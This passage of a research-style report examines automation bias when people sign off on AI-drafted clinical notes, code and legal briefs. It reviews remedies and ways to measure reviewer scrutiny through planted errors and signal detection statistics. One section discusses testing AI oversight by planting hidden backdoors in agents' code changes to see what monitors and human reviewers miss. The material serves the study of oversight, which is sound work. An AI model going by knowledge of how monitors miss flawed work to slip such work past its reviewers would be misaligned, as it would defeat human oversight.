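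The second explanation has somewhat better support, because Singh and colleagues tested the decision a reviewer actually makes. But it can't be the full explanation, since the eye-tracking study found that reviewers looked longer at code labelled as AI-written. Both explanations may be true of the same person.

Some reviewers may misjudge how closely they check, while others may distrust AI code in general but not the particular draft they are reviewing. To tell the two groups apart, researchers could plant errors in drafts and ask reviewers, straight after each one, how closely they had checked it and how likely they would have been to notice a serious mistake. Reviewers who misjudge their checking would give high estimates and still miss many of the errors. Reviewers in the second group might admit that they had barely checked the draft because it looked fine.

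## What has been shown to make reviewers check more

A signer who weighs only her own time checks a draft if p × d × L > C, where p is the prevalence of errors, d the chance that her check finds one, L her own loss from a missed error and C the cost of checking. Most remedies try to move one of these terms. Holding her to account raises L, a link to the source lowers C, and sorting drafts by risk raises p in the pile she reads. (Bonus pay also raises L, but the small bonus in Beck and colleagues' emissions task had no consistent effect.)

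Many of the experiments report "overreliance", the share of wrong suggestions that people accept. Like a catch rate, this figure means little unless we also know how often people accept correct suggestions.

### Holding signers to account

People who expect to have to explain a decision should gather more evidence before making it. The best-known test of this with automation is a 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, who also ran the flight simulator study. According to *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), participants showed less automation bias when they were responsible for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019) reports that errors of both omission and commission fell.

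The effect has been harder to find in people who already have something at stake. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional airline pilots in simulated flights and found that imposing accountability made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable did better, but that comparison was made after the fact and may only show that conscientious pilots feel more accountable and are also more careful. Doctors and lawyers who sign drafts are probably more like the pilots than like students in a laboratory. They already know they are answerable, so a reminder adds little to L.

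Kupfer and colleagues tested whether telling people they are responsible for a decision makes them check more. They had 93 people, mostly psychology students, choose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs, using a dashboard that scored the applicants and misjudged three per job. One group read that European data protection law made them responsible for the decision, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning afterwards. This group felt more responsible than the control group (3.5 against 2.6 on a five-point scale) but didn't check significantly more.

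The effect of accountability also depends on whom people answer to. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews research on when accountability reduces a bias, has no effect or makes the bias worse. According to Wilkins's summary, it usually helps most when people learn about it before they decide and don't know what their audience thinks. If they do know, they can simply agree, as an engineer might when the boss wants the release out today. In an experiment with 191 people, *The social context of accountability* found that accountable raters who had heard the supervisor's low opinion of someone gave that person lower and less accurate ratings. Similarly, *Do the Right Thing* found that advertising staff sometimes favoured information that was acceptable to the people they answered to over information that was accurate.

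Employers can hold people accountable for how a decision turned out or for the process they used to reach it. When errors are rare, outcomes reveal little about how carefully someone checked, because work approved without checking will nearly always turn out fine. Lerner and Tetlock's review favours process accountability. However, de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, found that it improved judgement in simpler tasks but not in more complex ones, where the right answer depended on how several cues combined. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, also argue that the experiments favouring it have gaps, such as limited study of relations between managers and staff.

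Another problem with process accountability is that a manager usually sees only a record of the process. This can backfire, as the clinic's doctor shows. With the old model, her three-minute check was worth 4.8 minutes to her. If the clinic adds a box that says "I have reviewed this note", and ticking it halves the trouble she faces when an error surfaces, the check is worth only 2.4 minutes, less than the three it takes. She stops checking but still ticks the box, so the clinic has a more complete record and catches fewer errors.

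This only works for her if investigators accept the tick as evidence. If they compared it with how long the note was open, a false tick might get her into more trouble. But fear of blame already changes what doctors write, as the UC Irvine interviews showed. A hedged diagnosis protects the doctor whether or not she has read the rest of the note.

Organisations may like accountability because it is easy to announce. Wilkins found only two published experiments on it among people who monitor automation. A signer would need the effect to last for years, but Wilkins points out that nobody knows how long it lasts.

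### Warnings and orders to verify

Skitka's second simulator experiment, in which adding a co-pilot did not help, also compared three kinds of training. One group of students learned that they could verify the computer aid's instructions, and a second group learned that they must. A third group was also told to verify, and learned about errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them. Half of the students saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction the aid gave.

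The students who had learned about the errors followed an average of 2.59 of the aid's six wrong instructions. Those who were told they could verify followed 3.84, and those who were told they must followed 3.31, which was not a reliable improvement. The "Verify" prompt had no effect. So the order to verify did little unless students were also told what tends to go wrong. Sullivan & Cromwell's instruction to its lawyers was closer to the order without that explanation.

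None of the training reduced omissions, perhaps because a wrong instruction at least gives a person a moment at which to check.

Kupfer and colleagues also warned one group that systems like the dashboard make errors. In the first task this group opened an average of 15 pages of detail about the applicants, against eight for the control group. But only four of the 18 measures of checking differed reliably between the two groups, and three of those concerned transcripts of chatbot interviews, which could not have exposed the dashboard's mistakes. The warned group chose no better applicants, yet rated its own decisions more highly (4.3 against 3.7 out of 5). People who opened more pages tended to choose better applicants, but the warned group did too little of its extra checking in places that could reveal the dashboard's mistakes.

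Warnings attached to language models have had similar results. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which 400 people received a model's advice while solving logic problems and estimating quantities in pictures. The researchers tried a permanent disclaimer, highlights on the words where the model's output was uncertain, and advice that implied the answer without stating it. Each reduced overreliance in at least some settings. But they generally didn't make people better at relying on the advice only when it was right, and in some conditions people became more confident after poor decisions.

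### Signing at the top of the form

A 2012 paper reported that people filled in tax and insurance forms more honestly if they signed the declaration at the top instead of the bottom, but this finding has not held up. The researchers' explanation was that signing first reminds people to be honest before they fill in the form. The remedy would have been easy to adopt, since it only required moving the signature line.

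Signing at the beginning of a document rather than the end doesn't seem to reduce dishonesty. Kristal, Whillans and colleagues (2020), five of whom had co-written the 2012 paper that reported the effect, found no effect in five related experiments. They then failed to reproduce one of the original results in a larger test whose analysis they had registered in advance (*Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty*). The 2012 paper included a field experiment at a car insurer. Data Colada, a blog that investigates research data, says in *Clusterfake* that the data from that experiment were fabricated, though the bloggers don't know for sure by whom. The journal retracted the paper in 2021 (Retraction Watch, *Highly criticized paper on dishonesty retracted*).

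Other rituals may work slightly better. Across seven preregistered studies, *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* found that a written promise to behave honestly might reduce dishonesty slightly.

Even a ritual that made people perfectly honest wouldn't necessarily make them careful. It could stop a signer who knows she hasn't read the note from claiming that she has. It wouldn't improve the review by the developer who read every line of code in an unfamiliar language, because he would have sworn to it in good faith.

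### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

A suggestion can become an anchor, a starting point from which people adjust too little. Reviewers who form their own view before seeing the suggestion have something to compare it with. Requiring them to do so is what designers call a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes the user think before going on.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) ran the standard test with a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. After exclusions, 199 online workers looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. Some saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation straight away. Others had to decide for themselves, wait 30 seconds or click a button, depending on the version, before they saw the suggestion. Results did not differ reliably between these three versions, so the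 table pools them.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forced to pause or decide first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | n/a | 64% | 48% |

With forcing, the share of people who got the ingredient right despite bad advice more than tripled, though they still did much worse than people with no AI. Overall accuracy barely changed. If a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, the figures imply that accuracy on the other three quarters fell from about 72% to 67%, so people also rejected some good advice. If only 1% of suggestions were wrong, that loss would outweigh the gain unless the errors were much more harmful than the needless corrections.

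Participants found the forcing versions more complex to use, but no more mentally demanding. When the advice was bad, the gain in fully correct answers was reliable only among people who said they enjoy thinking hard, and these people may need the help least.

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, looked at what happens after the first judgement. In their first experiment, 150 people in Spain read witness statements and rated how likely it was that a defendant was guilty, with help from a fictitious AI. One group made a judgement before seeing the AI's view, and the other saw the AI's view first. In the one case where the AI contradicted the evidence, 66% of those who judged first got it right, against 37% of the other group. After the first group saw the AI's view and could revise their answers, the share who were right fell to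 43%, compared with 34% in the other group at the same step, a difference that could be chance.

Most of the benefit disappeared once people saw the AI's answer. An organisation that wants independent judgement should keep the signer's first answer and look into any disagreement with the AI, because the signer may resolve it in the AI's favour. In the two cases where the AI was right, 63% of people who had seen its view first got both right, against 35% of those who judged alone.

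Tests with language models are newer, and their results are less clear. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people plans and drafts from GPT-4o, now an old model, for five writing tasks. Three of the drafts contained planted errors. Before giving feedback, some people had to identify the assumptions behind the AI's plan, some had to say what would change if one step were different, and some did both. Neither question was reliably better than no question at all, but the question about assumptions did beat the what-if question, and the researchers write that it "most effectively reduced overreliance".

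In an adjusted analysis in the same paper, the assumptions group even did worse than the group with no question. But that analysis also reverses which tasks were hard, so the researchers may have swapped the codes for right and wrong answers. Participants preferred the what-if question, which had the highest rate of overreliance. *Is That Clear?* (2026) notes the same mismatch in earlier research, where steps that made people deliberate reduced overreliance but users rated them worse. It also cites an experiment in which people got better at spotting flawed claims when questions prompted them to reason about a language model's answer.

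Having reviewers form their own judgment before they see the AI's suits work that ends in a verdict. *DOCUEVAL* (2025), a tool for assessing documents, makes reviewers complete their own evaluation before it shows them the AI's, but the paper reports no test of whether this improves the result. The method is hard to apply to a whole draft. A doctor who first decides what a clinical note should say has more or less written it, which is the verification dilemma again. A quicker version might be for the doctor to list the drugs, doses and allergies before opening the draft. That could catch omissions, which few other remedies do.

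### Explanations

An explanation can make a bad recommendation more persuasive instead of helping the reviewer find its flaw. In a Harvard Business School field experiment, 228 evaluators screened entries to an innovation competition, some with only a language model's verdict and some with a written rationale as well. The rationales made them agree with the AI more often on subjective criteria. More agreement isn't necessarily worse, since there is no settled right answer to whether an idea is promising, but it doesn't show that the evaluators checked more carefully.

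The pattern is clearer for tasks with a right answer. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* describes a controlled experiment on what makes people rely on a language model's answers. Explanations alone made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the answers included links to sources or when the explanations contained inconsistencies.

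*Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) concludes from earlier experiments that explanations on their own don't reduce overreliance. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes one exception: explanations helped if they made checking the advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. For example, a paragraph on why a contract clause is enforceable gives the reader nothing to check it against, while a link to the statute makes checking easier. Abridge's links from the note to the transcript also make checking easier, but anything missing from the note has no link.

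Showing reviewers the machine's confidence scores looks less promising. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, people managed uncrewed vehicles with an automated adviser. Seeing more information about the adviser's reasoning made them better at deciding when to follow its advice, but seeing its confidence scores did not. Buçinca and colleagues also found no reliable benefit from adding a confidence figure to an explanation.

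A reviewer's own knowledge may matter more than the interface. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed data from an earlier study whose conclusions were optimistic about simple ways for people to check a model's answers. They found that the checkers had knowledge the model lacked, which probably contributed to the good results, and they expect that advantage to shrink as models improve. A doctor who was in the room with the patient will keep some of it, but an engineer reviewing code in a language she barely knows may have none.

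### A second signer

If one reviewer catches 60% of errors and a second independently catches 60% of the rest, together they catch 84%. Hospitals have relied on this reasoning for decades when nurses give high-risk medicines, but there is little evidence that it works. Koyama and colleagues reviewed the research in 2020 and found too little evidence to say whether two people checking a medicine prevents more errors than one. Westbrook and colleagues observed nurses giving about 5,000 doses in a children's hospital. The nurses nearly always did the required double checks, but rarely independently, because the second nurse usually already had the first one's answer. The study found limited evidence that double-checking improved safety.

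Independence decides whether the second check is worth its cost. Take the clinic with the better model, where ten of 1,000 notes contain a serious error. The first reader spends 3,000 minutes and catches six of them, or 500 minutes per error. An independent second reader also spends 3,000 minutes but has only four errors left to find. She catches 2.4 of them, at 1,250 minutes each. That is still worthwhile for everyone together, since a missed error does 2,000 minutes' worth of harm in total. If she mostly defers to the first reader and catches only 20% of what is left, each error takes 3,750 minutes to find, and the clinic would do better to spend the time elsewhere. (These figures also assume that the first reader doesn't relax because a second is coming, as Butler Snow's lawyers did.)

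Amazon appeared to try this remedy for code in March 2026. After a series of outages on its shopping site, the Financial Times reported on an internal briefing that linked a "trend of incidents" partly to "Gen-AI assisted changes". According to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, the newspaper reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's sign-off for all AI-assisted changes.

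Amazon denied that it required senior approval. It told Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, that only one of the incidents was related to AI and that none involved AI-written code. The report of the requirement was based on an email from a senior vice president, Dave Treadwell, so Amazon may have considered the rule and dropped it, or applied it more narrowly than the report suggested. Either way, no results have been published, and the episode is not evidence that senior approval works.

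A rule like this would also take up the time of the people best able to find errors. If senior engineers had to approve every AI-assisted change, they would soon have more changes than they could review carefully, and they would probably catch a smaller share of the errors.

### Sorting drafts by risk

The strongest evidence for any remedy comes from breast screening, where the remedy involves less human reading. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In a randomised trial of about 106,000 women, an AI system scored each scan for risk, and the score determined whether one or two radiologists read it. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in The Lancet in January 2026.

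Radiologists using the AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for the usual two readers, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common, though that difference could be due to chance. In interim results, the radiologists' reading workload was 44% lower.

The trial shows that fewer human readings can go together with better detection in real practice. It doesn't show that sorting alone caused the improvement, because radiologists also had the AI's assessment when they read the scans. Their task also differed from signing off on an AI's draft, because they looked at the original images. A doctor checking an AI-drafted visit note would have to replay the visit to do the same.

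Sorting could help with drafts by concentrating the errors. Suppose a tool flags 100 of the clinic's 1,000 notes, including six of the ten flawed ones. Prevalence in the flagged pile is 6%, well above the 2.5% at which checking is worthwhile for the doctor, so she reads it. She catches 3.6 errors in 300 minutes, or one every 83 minutes. More frequent errors should also be easier to notice, if the low-prevalence effect applies.

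The drawback is that the doctor has no reason of her own to read the other 900 notes, even though four of them are flawed. That rate, 0.44%, is still above the 0.25% at which checking is worthwhile for everyone together. The clinic also has to audit the notes the tool didn't flag to know that the tool finds six errors in ten rather than two. Vercel sorts its code changes this way, but its evidence is much weaker than the Swedish trial's.

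### Automated checks that run first

A program can check the draft for errors before the signer sees it. In their companies' own tests, Anthropic's classifier and Abridge's checker both catch most of the errors they look for, though Abridge's can't find omissions.

People may become less careful once they know a checker has run. The flight simulator study comes closest to testing this directly, because its aid was a monitor that announced problems. Students with the monitor overlooked far more of the events it missed than students without it, but they still did better overall.

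If a doctor checks less carefully because a program has already checked the notes, she and the program together may catch fewer errors than she would alone, depending on the mix of errors. Suppose a batch of notes contains 50 invented statements and 50 omissions, and a doctor working alone catches 60% of each, or 60 errors in total. A checker as good as Abridge's removes 97% of the inventions, which leaves 51 or 52 errors for her to find. If she stays as careful as before, about 79 errors get caught in total. If her catch rate falls to 22%, the total drops back to about 60, and at any lower rate the clinic would catch more errors without the checker. It would help to tell the doctor exactly what the program can't detect, though nobody seems to have tested whether that keeps her attention on omissions.

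### Which remedies have the best evidence

The table ranks the remedies by how well the evidence supports them, not by how large their effects might be. The top two mainly change which errors are left for people to find.

| Remedy | Best evidence | Result | What it was tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting by risk | Randomised trial with about 106,000 women | More cancers found with less reading | Image-reading AI |
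| Automated checks first | 1,053 planted commands, and a flight simulator | High catch rates, but people miss more of what the checker misses | A current coding agent for the catch rate, a 1990s simulator for relaxing |
| Judging first | Randomised online experiments | Fewer wrong suggestions followed, and some right ones lost | Simulated AI, with one inconclusive test on GPT-4o |
| Links to sources | A controlled experiment | Less reliance on wrong answers | Language models |
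| Teaching people about typical errors | 144 students in a simulator | Fewer wrong instructions followed, no fewer omissions | Older or mock systems only |
| Accountability | Simulator experiments | Helped in one, but not with professional pilots | Older or mock systems only |
| A second signer | Observation of nurses | Little sign of added safety | Medicines and a flight simulator |
| Signing at the top | Six failed replications | No effect | Forms, without AI |

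Results from older systems may not apply to AI-written drafts. A student in the simulator could check the aid by glancing at a gauge that was always right, so once she had learned to look, she would see the error. A signer who has learned to distrust an AI's brief still has to find and read the cases it cites.

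## How to measure whether a sign-off involved scrutiny

Suppose a hospital tries one of these remedies and wants to know whether its doctors now check their notes more carefully. Its software already records how many notes they approve, how long each note stays open and how much of the text they change. These figures are easy to collect, but they don't measure errors. To measure scrutiny directly, someone has to know which drafts contained errors, either because they planted the errors or because an expert looked for them.

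### Why cheap measures mislead

Each of the usual measures can make a careful signer look careless and a careless one look careful.

| Measure | Careful, but looks careless | Careless, but looks careful | How to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | Nearly all the drafts were sound | The signer rejects drafts at random | Reject a few sound drafts every week |
| Time spent | An engineer read the code before the pull request opened | A doctor left the note open over lunch | Keep the page open while doing other work |
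| Edit rate | The note needed no changes | A doctor softens the greeting and leaves the wrong diagnosis | Reword a sentence or two |
| Comment count | The code was fine, or the reviewer raised her concerns in person | A reviewer comments on variable names and misses a security hole | Have an AI write the comments |

At UC Davis, for instance, physicians' average edit rates ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%, but the range doesn't show who caught more errors.

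A signer's confidence, like the time they spend, can be a misleading measure of scrutiny. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of showing people what an AI agent had done. With a new interface, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change. A manager might have mistaken the shorter times for skimming, or the higher confidence for better accuracy.

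The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has also used agreement as a warning sign. In 2019 it said organisations should flag reviewers who routinely agree with an AI system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output, according to Data Protection Report (2019), a legal blog. Their decisions may then legally count as fully automated. The lack of evidence matters because routine agreement alone could just mean that the system is accurate.

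Measures that are easy to collect are most useful for deciding whose work to examine more closely. UC Davis, for example, plans to watch for jumps in unedited notes.

### When time is informative

Review time is more useful to an auditor who can compare it with the minimum time needed to read the document. Suppose a reviewer reads 400 words a minute, which is very fast. She needs at least 90 seconds to read a 600-word note. The table shows how long she kept each of 200 such notes open before signing.

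| Notes | Time open | Most she could have read of each |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 90 seconds or more | 100% |
| 40 | 45 seconds | 50% |
| 40 | 9 seconds | 10% |

Across all 200 notes, she could have read at most 72% of the text. If errors are spread evenly and she has to read an error to catch it, she can catch at most 72% of them. Her actual catch rate could be far lower, because this calculation assumes that she read for every second each note was open and recognised every error she read.

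The ceiling depends on assumptions about how much she had to read and where she read it. If the medication list is 60 words long, she could have read it in nine seconds, so she could have checked the doses even in her fastest approvals. She might also notice an omission without reading every word. The auditor also has to count any time she spent on the draft elsewhere.

Laboratories that examine cervical smears for signs of cancer limit how fast screeners work by capping the number of slides they examine. Under standards proposed by the Wadsworth Center (2026), New York's public health laboratory, one person could examine at most 80 gynaecological slides in 24 hours, over a workday of at least eight hours. That allows an average of six minutes per slide. Federal rules also require laboratories to set a personal limit for each screener, using colleagues' rechecks of her slides, and to reassess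 it at least every six months. A hospital could likewise limit how many AI drafts a doctor signs in a day and base the limit on errors found in her signed notes.

### False guns in real luggage

Airports measure catch rates during real work, using a system called threat image projection. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reported that the US Federal Aviation Administration was about to introduce it. The software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the scan of a real passenger's bag. If the screener presses the alarm button, the system displays a message that the threat was false, and the screener examines the bag again without the added image. If the screener doesn't respond in time, the system records a miss and notifies the screener.

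In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million of these projections, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to get real prohibited items past the same screeners. Screeners who caught more projections also tended to catch more real items. The odds of catching a real item were nearly 1.5 times as high for a screener whose catch rate on the projections was one standard deviation higher.

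But screeners caught a smaller share of the real items (79%) than of the projected ones. Detection rates for the projections helped to distinguish better screeners from worse ones, but overestimated how many real threats they would find. One reason may be that some projections look fake. In earlier research that Buser and colleagues cite, screeners judged about a third of the images unrealistic, and Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that artificial-looking images may undermine the method. A planted error in a clinical note could also stand out if its style differed from the AI's.

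False alarms also need to be measured, because a baggage screener who raises many alarms will catch more threats even if he is no better at recognising them. *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) studied 333 people who screened cabin bags. Their individual alarm rates ranged from 0% to 19% when the system had projected no threat image. The cabin system couldn't count false alarms exactly, because some of those bags may have contained something dangerous. For checked luggage, the airport could insert images of entire bags that it knew were harmless. A test of signers likewise needs drafts that experts have confirmed to be sound, as well as drafts with planted errors.

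### Planting errors in notes, code and briefs

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) proposes a similar test for AI companies. A company would plant flaws throughout its AI agents' work, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, and report the share that both its automated monitors and its human reviewers missed. It would also report how often people overrode deliberately flawed proposals. According to the paper, nobody has published a comparable test of the people who review what the monitors flag.

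The company can measure a reviewer's catch rate by planting flaws in the work she receives, but to measure the whole arrangement it has to plant them across all the work. A reviewer who catches every flaw she sees may still never see most of them. Pistillo and colleagues report, for example, that Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week and that people review about 50.

The safest method is to change only what the signer sees, as Anthropic did when it showed a dangerous command in place of a harmless one. The table shows how this could work elsewhere.

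| Draft | Planted error | What happens if the signer approves it | Extra precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical note | A changed dose or a deleted allergy | The software blocks the signature and brings back the original note | Keep the altered text away from prescriptions, orders and the patient's own view of the record |
| Code | A missing permission check in a copy of the change | The software refuses the merge and deletes the copy | Give the copy no access to live systems or customer data |
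| Legal brief | An invented case, or a real one that doesn't support the argument | The software keeps the altered brief out of the filing system | Finish the test well before the deadline, and search other drafts for the false citation |

The software should block the altered draft by default, so that a crash or a lost record can't release it. It should also reveal the error at once, because a doctor who read a wrong dose without noticing might otherwise remember it when she next writes a prescription. The signer then has to review the original draft, because it may contain errors of its own. Someone other than the signer should keep a list of the planted errors and confirm every day that each one is gone. Urgent cases should be exempt.

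Signers should know that tests take place, but not which drafts are tests. The Houston Forensic Science Center managed this fairly well with fake cases that looked like routine evidence. *The Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2021) reports that the center submitted 973 of these cases between September 2015 and December 2018. Analysts completed 901 and recognised 51 as tests. A doctor would spot a fictitious patient more easily because she meets her patients. A hospital would therefore have to alter notes of real visits. Pistillo and colleagues caution that such tests probably overstate how much people catch in ordinary work, since people behave differently when they suspect a test.

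A department that tests its own doctors has a reason to choose easy errors, because it looks bad if they fail. In Houston, a division separate from the laboratory sections ran the tests. The record of the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) shows why that separation may matter. GAO found in 2016 that airports had not sent all their projection results to the national database, and reported that the TSA considered the pass rates from one of its covert-testing programmes unreliable. In 2019, according to Defense Daily, two TSA offices were running covert tests, but only one produced results of assured quality.

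### Catch rate, false-alarm rate and d′

Suppose a hospital plants errors in 20 of a doctor's notes and she catches 12. It also has experts confirm that 100 of her other drafts are sound, and she wrongly changes the content of five. Then:

catch rate = planted errors caught / planted errors = 12 / 20 = 60%

false-alarm rate = sound drafts wrongly changed / sound drafts = 5 / 100 = 5%

Signal detection theory combines the two rates into one measure of how well she tells flawed drafts from sound ones, called d′ ("d-prime"):

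d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate) = 0.253 − (−1.645) = 1.90

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A reviewer with a d′ of zero can't tell flawed drafts from sound ones at all. In the earlier low-prevalence example, the reviewer's suspicion was on average two standard deviations higher for flawed drafts than for sound ones, so her d′ was 2.

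A colleague with a catch rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 14.6% would also have a d′ of 1.90. She catches more errors only because she objects more readily. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes the related point that two people can perform equally well overall while demanding different amounts of evidence.

*EverydayBench* (2026) provides real figures, although its reviewers were AI systems. Its main AI judge caught 428 of 472 planted errors, such as swapped citations and altered numbers, and raised false alarms on 14 of 120 unaltered items, which gives a d′ of about 2.5. Two simpler judges caught fewer errors (81% and 83%), but nobody measured their false alarms, so the main judge may be better at recognising errors than they are, or it may just object more often.

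A low d′ can mean either that a signer lacks the knowledge to spot errors or that she isn't reading. Suppose a doctor catches 90% of errors in the notes she reads, with 5% false alarms, for a d′ of 2.93. If she approves half her notes unread, both rates halve and her d′ falls to 1.83, though she is as good at spotting errors as before. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for testing AI judgement in science, includes a step that compares performance under a neutral request with performance under an explicit request to audit. The same comparison could separate the two explanations for a signer's low d′. If a doctor catches far more planted errors when told to look for them, she has the knowledge but doesn't usually apply it.

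### How many planted errors a test needs

The doctor's true catch rate is very uncertain because she was tested on only 20 errors. She caught 12, which gives an exact 95% interval of about 36% to 81%, and her d′ could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.6. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, calculate that even with 100 flawed and 100 sound cases, d′ has a standard error of about 0.25, so its 95% interval extends roughly half a point either way.

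Now suppose the hospital wants to detect a fall in her catch rate from 60% to 40%. It plants n errors in an early period and n in a later one. The standard error of the difference between the two measured rates is

√[(0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6) / n] = √(0.48 / n)

By the usual convention, the true fall should be 2.8 standard errors. Of this, 1.96 limits the risk of declaring a change when there is none to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. So:

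0.20 = 2.8 × √(0.48 / n)

n = 2.8² × 0.48 / 0.20² ≈ 95

The hospital needs about 95 planted errors in each period, or 190 in total. If the doctor signs 300 notes a month and 3% contain a planted error, she sees nine a month, so each period would last more than ten months. Detecting a drop from 60% to 20% would take about 20 errors per period, so each period would last just over two months.

A hospital can measure a department's checking sooner than an individual doctor's. If 20 doctors each see nine planted errors a month, the 180 results are enough to detect a 20-point fall in their average detection rate from one month to the next, but not to identify whose checking has declined. Airport screeners see far more tests, an average of 345 every six months, but Buser and colleagues found that it took about 100 tests per screener to tell screeners apart with modest reliability. It took about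 200 to reach the minimum reliability they recommend when a score has consequences for the individual. A hospital should therefore not discipline a doctor for missing eight planted errors out of 20.

### Rechecking approved drafts

Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than the AI's own mistakes. To find out what signers miss in ordinary work, an expert can recheck a random sample of drafts without knowing who signed them or what the signer changed.

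Suppose an expert listens to the recordings of 200 visits and finds serious errors in 14 of the AI's drafts. Only then does she open the signed notes, and six of the errors are still there. The estimates are:

flawed notes that passed = 6 / 200 = 3%

catch rate for the AI's own errors = 8 / 14 = 57%

The 95% intervals are 1.1% to 6.4% for the share of notes that passed with an error and 29% to 82% for the catch rate. The catch rate is less certain because only 14 drafts were flawed. If the expert had opened only the signed notes, she could have estimated the first figure but not how many errors the doctors had caught.

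US laboratories must similarly recheck at least 10% of the cervical smears that a screener judged negative, including some chosen at random. Missed abnormalities would otherwise stay hidden among these smears, just as missed errors stay hidden among approved drafts.

The expert can also be wrong. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026), three experts judged the same 280 pieces of AI-assisted social science. Their average agreement was 0.67 on a scale where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If an expert finds only 80% of errors and she found six in the signed notes, the notes probably contained seven or eight. Planting errors in her sample would help to measure how many she misses. Adding a second expert helps less if both overlook the same difficult errors.

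Waiting for errors to surface takes less work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies record the defects in AI-generated work, how severe they were, how long they took to appear and what kind of human review the work had received. This would catch errors that a reviewer missed and that later caused a failure. It would probably miss most omissions in clinical notes. It could also make careful review look harmful if companies reserve it for their riskiest work.

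### Comparing overrides with the error rate

If rechecks have established how often the AI is wrong, an auditor can compare that figure with how often the signer overrides it, meaning that she rejects a draft or changes its content. With p for prevalence, c for the catch rate and f for the false-alarm rate:

override rate = pc + (1 − p)f

c = [override rate − (1 − p)f] / p

If 5% of drafts are flawed and the signer overrides 3% of all drafts, she reaches the earlier ceiling of catching 60% of the flawed ones only if every override is justified. If her overrides include 1% of the sound drafts, her catch rate is 41%. At 2% it is 22%, and at 3% it is 3%, the same as for the reviewer who rejected drafts at random.

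If a signer overrides a smaller share of drafts than the AI gets wrong, some errors are getting through. A match between the two rates proves very little, because the signer may be overriding correct drafts. The ICO's *Human review* guidance tells organisations to log overrides and the reasons for them, which would help an auditor tell which were justified. It also suggests "mystery shopping", which means giving reviewers deliberately misleading information.

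### Detecting a decline over months

To find out whether people check less with experience, a hospital has to test the same signers repeatedly with equally difficult errors. It could write 120 planted errors, test them on doctors outside the study, and sort them into four sets of similar difficulty. Each signer would get the sets in random order, one per quarter. A set that turned out harder than expected would then affect every quarter about equally instead of looking like a decline in checking. The share of notes with planted errors should stay the same, because people may look harder when errors are more common.

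No reviewer should see the same planted error twice, because familiarity could hide a real decline in scrutiny. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, the screeners' average catch rate rose over the four years. They may have become more skilled or learned to recognise the stored images, and the data can't show which.

Regularly rechecking the original drafts would show whether the AI had improved over the same months. Together, the two measurements help distinguish between explanations that the edit rate alone can't separate.

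| What changed | Error rate of the AI's drafts | Catch rate for planted errors | Edit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drafts improved | Falls | Steady | Falls |
| Signers check less | Steady | Falls | Falls |
| Both | Falls | Falls | Falls |

These are the measurements that Yu and colleagues lacked when they found that code reviewers were asking for fewer changes.

If both rates fall, signers may be checking less because the drafts improved, or because they have grown used to the tool. To tell which, the hospital could give the tool to a randomly chosen half of its doctors three months before the rest. Six months after the first group started, both groups would be using the same version, but the first would have three more months of experience with it. A lower catch rate in that group would suggest that doctors check less as they get used to the tool.

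Signers can also lose the ability to check. Gan and Gan cite a study of colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths that can turn into cancer. After clinics introduced an AI aid, doctors working without it found such a growth in 22.4% of procedures, down from 28.4% before. The study was observational, so the patients or the doctors' effort may have changed too. Occasionally testing signers on their own, with instructions to look for errors, would show whether they can still find them.

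### A proposed set of indicators

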